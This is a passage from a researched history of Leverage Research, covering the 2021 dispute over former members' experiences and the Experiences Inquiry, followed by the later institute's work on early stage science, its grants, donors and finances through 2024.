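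Kerry Vaughan, another staff member, was more combative. When a commenter wrote that Anders had struck him in 2012 as someone who wanted to lead a cult, Vaughan called this incredibly rude and told the commenter to stop treating Anders as if he were not a real person. Vaughan apologised after another reader pointed out that the commenter had later had significant discussions about Anders with people close to Leverage. Vaughan also complained of bullying and harassment by Leverage's critics. This complaint had some support from the former employee, who said that hate mail from effective altruists and rationalists had been the worst part of working at Leverage.

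### What members could say in public

Readers of the September exchange wanted to know whether former members were free to criticise Leverage. One asked the institute to release everyone from their nondisclosure agreements or publish their text. Hesketh-Rowe had already described the rules during the project. From 2012 to 2016, members needed permission to publish anything long online, and an approval team granted most requests. In 2016 Leverage gave general permission for long pieces unrelated to work. Anders did not recall ever refusing permission for ordinary personal writing.

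Besides these rules, there was an "Ecosystem Dissolution Agreement" for members leaving at the end of the project. A LessWrong reader who collected documents from the dispute compared it to a nondisclosure agreement that depended on social enforcement. Such an agreement can keep people quiet even if it has no legal force, especially when former colleagues still rely on one another for friendship and work. One of Leverage's usual reasons for secrecy was the risk of misuse. That risk may justify withholding a technique, but it is a poor reason to discourage someone from describing how colleagues treated them.

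People who wrote about Leverage felt pressure from outside the organization as well as from within it. The September post was anonymous partly because its writer did not want to be known for saying things that Leverage might find unflattering. The former employee who replied also stayed anonymous, but because they feared that saying anything positive would have bad consequences for them.

### Zoe Curzi's account

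In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published *My Experience with Leverage Research*. The description here relies on responses to the essay, not the essay itself. According to Leverage Research, it covers 2017 to 2019 and indicates that she suffered substantial psychological effects from taking part in the psychology research. In his reply to her, Anders wrote that it was terrible that Leverage's narratives, including his own, had made her feel that her funding, her rest and her choice of how to deal with her own mind were compromised. He also mentioned ill effects after she left.

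Curzi's essay changed the debate because it was the first public, first-hand support for many of the September claims. One commenter had written that people criticised Leverage for habits common among EA and rationalist organisations. He later added that he found Curzi's account very concerning and unlike anything he had encountered at the others.

### Anders's apology

Anders first posted a short note saying he was deeply sorry and did not plan to push back. He called Curzi's post "basically honest" and said it had taken incredible courage to write. He then addressed her directly, writing that something really bad had clearly happened to her and that it was in some way his fault. He blamed arrogance, especially his own, for Leverage's habit of dismissing useful advice from conventional sources. He also thought that shutting out the rest of society had left room for "extreme and harmful narratives".

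He also wrote that he had not expected these effects at all. He may have meant only the particular effects Curzi described, including those that began after she left, and he might not have foreseen those. But since the safety meeting of July 2018, he had known of colleagues' warnings that the research was hurting people.

In a formal letter that followed, Anders promised to pay for therapy that employees of any organisation in the ecosystem had needed, and to publish more about intention research. The letter named several intermediaries, including Anna Salamon of CFAR, for people who did not trust Leverage. It also announced that Leverage would publicly dissociate itself from the rationalist community. The therapy offer was the most substantial commitment because it covered people who had never worked for the nonprofit itself.

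On October 23, Anders and Salamon discussed Curzi's essay and Leverage's history on Anders's video channel. Technical problems destroyed most of the video, but the audio resurfaced and a LessWrong user published it with *Transcript for Geoff Anders and Anna Salamon's Oct. 23 conversation*. In the chat log included in the *Transcript*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled a fierce argument between Anders and Salamon at the 2014 EA Summit about dualism, the view that mind and matter are distinct. He said the argument had given him nightmares and was a large part of why he distanced himself from Leverage.

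Habryka, Rob Bensinger and others also offered a $100,000 bounty for information after Curzi's essay appeared. According to LessWrong's topic page, *Leverage Research*, the bounty originally covered only negative information, and they later extended it to positive information. The change was sensible, because a reward for bad news alone would have made any later accusation easier to dismiss.

### Cathleen and Jonathan

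Two more former members soon wrote about their time at Leverage. Jonathan's account runs from 2017 into 2020. *In Defense of Attempting Hard Things*, by Cathleen, the former head of operations, covers 2012 to 2019, so she could compare the final conflicts with what came before them. Curzi and Jonathan wrote mainly about the period when intention research was dividing the group, which may explain some of the difference in tone between the accounts.

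Leverage calls Cathleen's account the most extensive and accurate published so far, lists Jonathan's without judging it, and disputes much of Curzi's. Leverage has an obvious interest in preferring a history by someone who remains proud of the project, but Cathleen is also frank about the project's failures, which makes her account hard to use as an endorsement. One LessWrong reader thought the details she gave undermined Leverage's picture of itself, despite her admiration for Anders.

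Her account also reopened the argument over how rationalists had treated Leverage. A reader rejected the idea that rationalists had dismissed connection theory without debate. He pointed out that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, had introduced it to LessWrong, saying he was excited about the new organisation but had concerns about its methods.

### The Experiences Inquiry

Leverage's formal response to Curzi was the Experiences Inquiry, which it began in 2021 and published in April 2022. Matthew Fallshaw, a Paradigm board member, led the inquiry. He contacted 45 current and former team members and interviewed 15, several of them at length. *Leverage Research* quotes the report's summary of what they said.

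Almost all the interviewees described their experience as positive or strongly positive overall. Most also reported very difficult periods but said they would still choose to do it again. A small minority could not say whether the good had outweighed the bad, and were still dealing with the effects. The interviewees disagreed with Curzi's overall picture of Leverage, but most believed she was honestly trying to convey her own experience and that others had been through something similar. The inquiry concluded that about three to five of some 43 members may have had very negative experiences overall, particularly between 2017 and 2019. Leverage's later FAQ puts the total membership at about 45.

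That is roughly 7 to 12 per cent of the group, but the figure is uncertain because two-thirds of the people contacted gave no interview. The LessWrong reader who collected the documents found the estimate plausible, but noted that people with largely negative experiences had refused to talk to the investigators and thought the report gave this too little weight. The investigators therefore had to rely partly on what colleagues believed about people who had not taken part. The inquiry is good evidence that several members had very bad experiences and that many others did not, but the number with very bad experiences could be higher than estimated. An average over the whole membership also understates the risk to those most involved in intention research.

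The inquiry was also not independent, because Fallshaw sat on the board of Paradigm, and Anders led both Paradigm and Leverage, the project under investigation. The same LessWrong reader reported that Fallshaw, in an October 2021 email, had called some earlier posts, apparently not Curzi's, disingenuous and deliberately misleading. Anyone who had helped with the September post had reason to hesitate before confiding in him.

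Goodwill alone might not have solved this. In the discussion that autumn, Salamon described a meeting where current and former CFAR staff had tried to name things CFAR had kept out of sight, and hoped Leverage's former members could do something similar. CFAR's former curriculum director replied that he had turned down his invitation because he could not believe he was welcome or that it would be safe to attend. Such people would have been more likely to talk to an outside investigator who promised confidentiality.

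The inquiry identified nine factors and seven mistakes that contributed to the bad experiences. Leverage Research summarises the main sources as disappointment at the project's collapse, the conflicts near its end, and intention research. It lists the mistakes as follows:

- having no specific vision for the organisation
- too little central organisation and support
- too little engagement with the public
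- disdain for conventional wisdom
- too much tolerance for conflict
- giving too little weight to whether people suited the project
- relying too heavily on psychological solutions

These are real admissions, and the disdain for conventional wisdom matches what Anders had told Curzi. But none of the headings mentions the power that Anders or the trainers held over other members, which was the main worry in the September post. The inquiry instead blamed a lack of central organisation. Both problems could exist together, since a group with little formal management can still defer heavily to its founder.

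By January 2023, Leverage's position was more guarded than Anders's first response. In its FAQ, Leverage accepts that Curzi had "genuine negative experiences" but disputes her account "on much of the substance and implication". This does not strictly contradict Anders, because an honest account can still be mistaken. But the FAQ does not list the disputed statements, so readers cannot check the objection against other testimony.

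The FAQ also counts both Curzi and Cathleen among the three to five people with very negative experiences, even though Cathleen defends the project and Leverage recommends her account. The estimate therefore reflects how badly people suffered, not how many former members think Leverage was a mistake.

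## The later institute and its work on early stage science

In July 2019 Leverage posted a notice on its website saying that the groups in its ecosystem were splitting off to run their own projects and that one of them would write up and distribute some of the work. An EA Forum user quoted the notice in a thread titled *Leverage Research shutting down*, but Anders kept the nonprofit going as a small institute that studies how sciences get started. He hoped that the old psychology research might become a science.

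### The reorganisation

The new institute dropped much of Leverage 1.0's work. Hesketh-Rowe announced in 2019 that it would stop researching which causes deserve priority, leave training to Paradigm and run no more projects to build the EA movement. It would teach people about early stage science, fund promising projects and do its own research, particularly in the social sciences. She expected the researchers to work with academics and submit their results to outside review. Management was now centralized under Anders as executive director, so teams could no longer choose their own direction.

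By September 2021 the institute had four staff, all working remotely because of the pandemic, so nobody lived at the office any more. Hesketh-Rowe, the former chief executive of CEA, handled public engagement. Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at a foundation that funds research on improving science, managed the early stage science programme. Introducing the podcast interview *Kerry Vaughan on the history of science and building intellectually generative communities*, Fowler (2022) said that Vaughan also studied whether failures of scientific ethics had slowed scientific progress. Vaughan wrote about psychology too, including the 2022 paper on intention research.

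The institute became much more open. It published newsletters, an annual report and a long FAQ. Its *LR Strategic Landscape Updates* collects recordings of its twice-yearly public strategy talks, along with an internal strategy document from June 2022. Staff also engaged with critics at length. When Jeff Kaufman showed them a draft of his critique, *Research Deprioritizing External Communication*, in December 2021, he and the staff exchanged more than 10,000 words of email over three weeks, until he ran out of time and motivation.

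### How young sciences advance

The institute's central hypothesis comes from Leverage Research's paper *Studying Early Stage Science*, which contrasts mature and early stage science. In a mature science, large groups of people share a theory, trust their precise instruments and make many small discoveries that fit what they already know. In an early stage science, researchers face strange phenomena with crude instruments and disagree about both theory and practice. They make progress anyway, sometimes with the help of theories that turn out to be wrong. Better instruments lead to better theories, which help people build better instruments.

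Leverage Research suspects that the social sciences have disappointed partly because their researchers copy the methods of present-day physics and chemistry to win funding and look scientific. Physics and chemistry first went through a stage of looser exploration, which the social sciences may still need.

The invention of the battery illustrates what the institute means by early stage science. Luigi Galvani, an Italian physician, hung dissected frogs' legs on iron hooks and found that they twitched when he touched them with another piece of metal. He concluded that the legs were generating electricity. Alessandro Volta thought the metals were responsible, but the current was probably too weak to make a spark or give a noticeable shock. So he used his tongue as a detector, because he knew from earlier experiments that an electric charge on the tongue tastes bitter. Some combinations of metals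 produced the taste, which convinced him that the metals were the source. He later stacked zinc and copper separated by brine-soaked cloth or cardboard and got a strong, steady current. This stack, the voltaic pile, was the forerunner of the modern battery.

Galvani had misunderstood the twitching, but he had found the phenomenon that Volta needed. Volta's detector was a sensation that nobody else could inspect. Both men would have looked like poor bets by the standards of a mature science, and Leverage thinks today's funders may be turning away people like them.

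Leverage's psychology research is similar, since belief reporting also relies on private sensations. But the same paper contains a less encouraging example. In 1643 the astronomer Antonius Rheita announced new moons around Jupiter and Saturn. When others could not find them, he said that only his new telescope was powerful enough. In 1647 Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have a still more powerful telescope, settled the matter by persuading astronomers that the moons were fixed stars behind the planets. Someone with a new instrument may be seeing what others miss or may be mistaken, and it can take an independent observer to tell which.

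How the institute chooses cases makes this problem worse. Its researchers start from a science that works today, trace it back to its founding discoveries and study how people made them. They deliberately leave out failures because early research is hard to judge until a successful field has grown from it. But phrenologists also had odd observations, loose methods and a flawed theory, and no science came of their work. Studying only successes can show that these features do not rule out progress, but it cannot show whether they help or guide decisions about which strange new field to fund.

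An EA Forum reader also suspected in 2019 that Leverage had arrived at its view of history because it wanted to defend its psychology research, and pointed out that historical evidence can be made to support almost any conclusion. A staff member agreed that this was the right kind of thing to be sceptical about, and said that Leverage would change or abandon the programme if it found no pattern. The claims would have to fit the historical cases, make sense as an account of how people overcome obstacles to discovery, and eventually yield advice that helped working scientists. The last test is much the hardest to pass by motivated reasoning, but Leverage does not appear to have reported a result.

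Another reader asked whether any early stage science still exists, or whether the pattern occurred only when science itself was new. Leverage had no definition precise enough to settle such questions. The staff member would probably have excluded mathematics and philosophy, and doubted that Einstein's general relativity qualified, because it seemed to lack the experiments and improving instruments.

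Historians and philosophers already disagree about much of this. A researcher at the institute said that Thomas Kuhn also divided the development of science into phases, but thought the methods of the earliest phase were too mysterious to be worth studying. Leverage is working on the assumption that he was wrong. Many philosophers go further than Kuhn and deny that history can show how science ought to work. The researcher expected the institute's position to put off some academics, and said that it would assume for now that history can offer such guidance, without trying to prove it.

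### The case studies

The institute began with electricity so that it could compare several discoveries within one field. It estimated in 2021 that this history would need thirteen case studies, and by January 2023 it had written five. They cover:

- William Gilbert's discovery of "electricks"
- the Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge
- Benjamin Franklin's theory of electricity
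- the reception of Volta's electrophorus, which produces static charge
- Hans Christian Ørsted's discovery of electromagnetism

For the Leyden jar study, staff transcribed and translated three unpublished letters by Ewald von Kleist, one of the jar's inventors. Historians can use the transcriptions and translations even if they disagree with Leverage's theory.

*Isis*, a leading journal in the history of science, and *Lias*, which covers early modern intellectual history, had accepted essays that grew out of the case studies. Their acceptance is good evidence that the institute can do competent historical work, but it is not an endorsement of the larger hypothesis. Published assessments of that hypothesis by historians are hard to find.

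In its tax return for 2024, the institute estimated that today's successful sciences rest on 200 to 400 critical early discoveries, and said the electricity studies were still in progress. At the rate of its first three years, covering even 200 discoveries would take about 120 years. The institute will need many more researchers or will have to draw its conclusions from a small share of the discoveries.

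### Releasing the psychology methods

In 2019 Leverage planned to teach academics a couple of its introspective techniques for them to use in their own research. By September 2021 the plan had become a public "starter pack" for belief reporting and basic charting. Hesketh-Rowe said the institute was modelling it on how two sciences began, magnetism with Peregrinus in 1269 and electricity with Gilbert in 1600. She expected its release in early 2022.

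Vaughan's guide to belief reporting came out that November, along with a guide to the risks of introspection for researchers. The institute hoped an outside community would form around the methods and produce enough data for it to publish reports on the results.

Two years later, Anders had no outside results to present in *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research*. He wrote that the basic techniques were relatively easy to learn and the basic findings relatively easy to reproduce. If so, the lack of replications probably means few researchers were interested enough to try. Leverage could encourage attempts by publishing its old records. Anders says some anonymised data is available if anyone wants it, but he thinks new data would be cheaper and more convincing. Outsiders could still use the old data to count how often the charts had led to wrong predictions.

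He suggests that new researchers choose someone else if a person finds belief reporting hard, and start with a simpler part of a mind if another part is difficult to chart. This is a sensible way to learn a technique but a poor way to test rules that are supposed to hold for everyone, because the people and topics left out are the most likely to be exceptions.

### The Bottlenecks workshops

In June 2021 the institute organised a workshop called Bottlenecks in Science and Technology with the researchers José Luis Ricón and Adam Marblestone, at the Colorado headquarters of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic. Peter Thiel, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, gave the main talks. Other speakers discussed what was holding back progress in ten fields.

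Hesketh-Rowe credited the workshop with two results. Impetus Grants, which makes quick grants for research on ageing and had received at least $26 million in donations by that September, arose from a conversation there. People who met at the workshop also initiated a carbon-removal programme at Activate, an organisation that supports scientists who start companies. Both results are impressive if the workshop was decisive, but that is hard to know. The people involved already shared an interest in funding science differently and could have met elsewhere. Most of the credit belongs to those who raised the money and ran the programmes.

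Some participants held a follow-up event in London a few months later, and Anders wrote his summary of the psychology research for a 2024 workshop. Even so, Bottlenecks remained a small part of the institute's budget, at about $27,000 in 2024.

### Donors and the donation cap

The workshop helped Leverage win a $50,000 grant from Emergent Ventures, a programme that Cowen runs. In the same year, the institute limited donations to $10,000 a year from individuals and $50,000 from organisations. Leverage says it wanted better incentives than it had when a few technology entrepreneurs paid for most of its work, and did not want to grow faster than the public's understanding of what it did.

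The policy allows exceptions for donors who share the institute's outlook and respect its independence. As of January 2023 the only exception was the Thiel Foundation, which was giving $135,000 a year. Leverage said this was less than a third of its projected annual budget, but it would have been 44 per cent of all donations in 2022 if the foundation paid the full amount that year. Anders had courted Thiel, among other entrepreneurs, during Leverage 1.0. The cap may have helped Leverage find smaller donors, but it did little to reduce the institute's dependence on one large donor.

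### The institute today

ProPublica's *Leverage Research* collects the nonprofit's tax filings:

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $175,028 | $260,740 | $54,683 |
| 2021 | $343,339 | $309,098 | $88,922 |
| 2022 | $349,229 | $343,153 | $94,998 |
| 2023 | $409,499 | $609,457 | −$90,033 |
| 2024 | $392,590 | $430,580 | −$127,924 |

Donations did not cover spending in any of these years. The small surpluses of 2021 and 2022 came from other income. In 2023 the institute overspent by about $200,000, and that October Hesketh-Rowe and Vaughan stopped being officers. No reason appears in the filings. The institute's spending on pay and benefits fell from $444,000 in 2023 to $194,000 in 2024. It ended 2024 owing $135,480, with $4,871 in cash, enough for about four days at that year's rate of spending.

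Anders still leads the institute. Civic Intelligence's profile, *Leverage Research*, reproduces the 2024 return, which lists three employees and names Anders as chief executive, chair of the board and treasurer. Melinda Bradley is chief operating officer. As treasurer, Anders reviews the return on the board's behalf, and nobody audits the accounts independently. Small charities often do without an audit, and the return lists two of the three voting board members as independent. Still, Anders has a lot of authority for one person in an organisation whose first version suffered because nobody could overrule him.

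The institute has also begun making grants, which came to about $160,000 in 2024, or 37 per cent of its spending. The largest went to the Quantum Biology Technology Institute in Los Angeles ($79,860) and the Foundation for Future Aesthetics in Florida ($50,038). It is hard to tell which programmes the grants served, because the return appears to divide them by an accounting formula: 55 per cent to the study of science, 38 per cent to introspection and 7 per cent to Bottlenecks, the same proportions as total programme spending.

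An undated showcase on Webflow, a website-building service, appears to describe the institute's newer site. It presents Leverage as leading an independent effort to "revitalize science" by building and supporting research teams inside and outside universities. This is closer to the recent grants than to the original plan to study the history of discovery.

Anders's November 2024 summary of the psychology research appears to be the institute's latest dated research publication. The nonprofit still existed on November 18, 2025, when Bradley signed its 2024 tax return, but the return doesn't cover any work after 2024.
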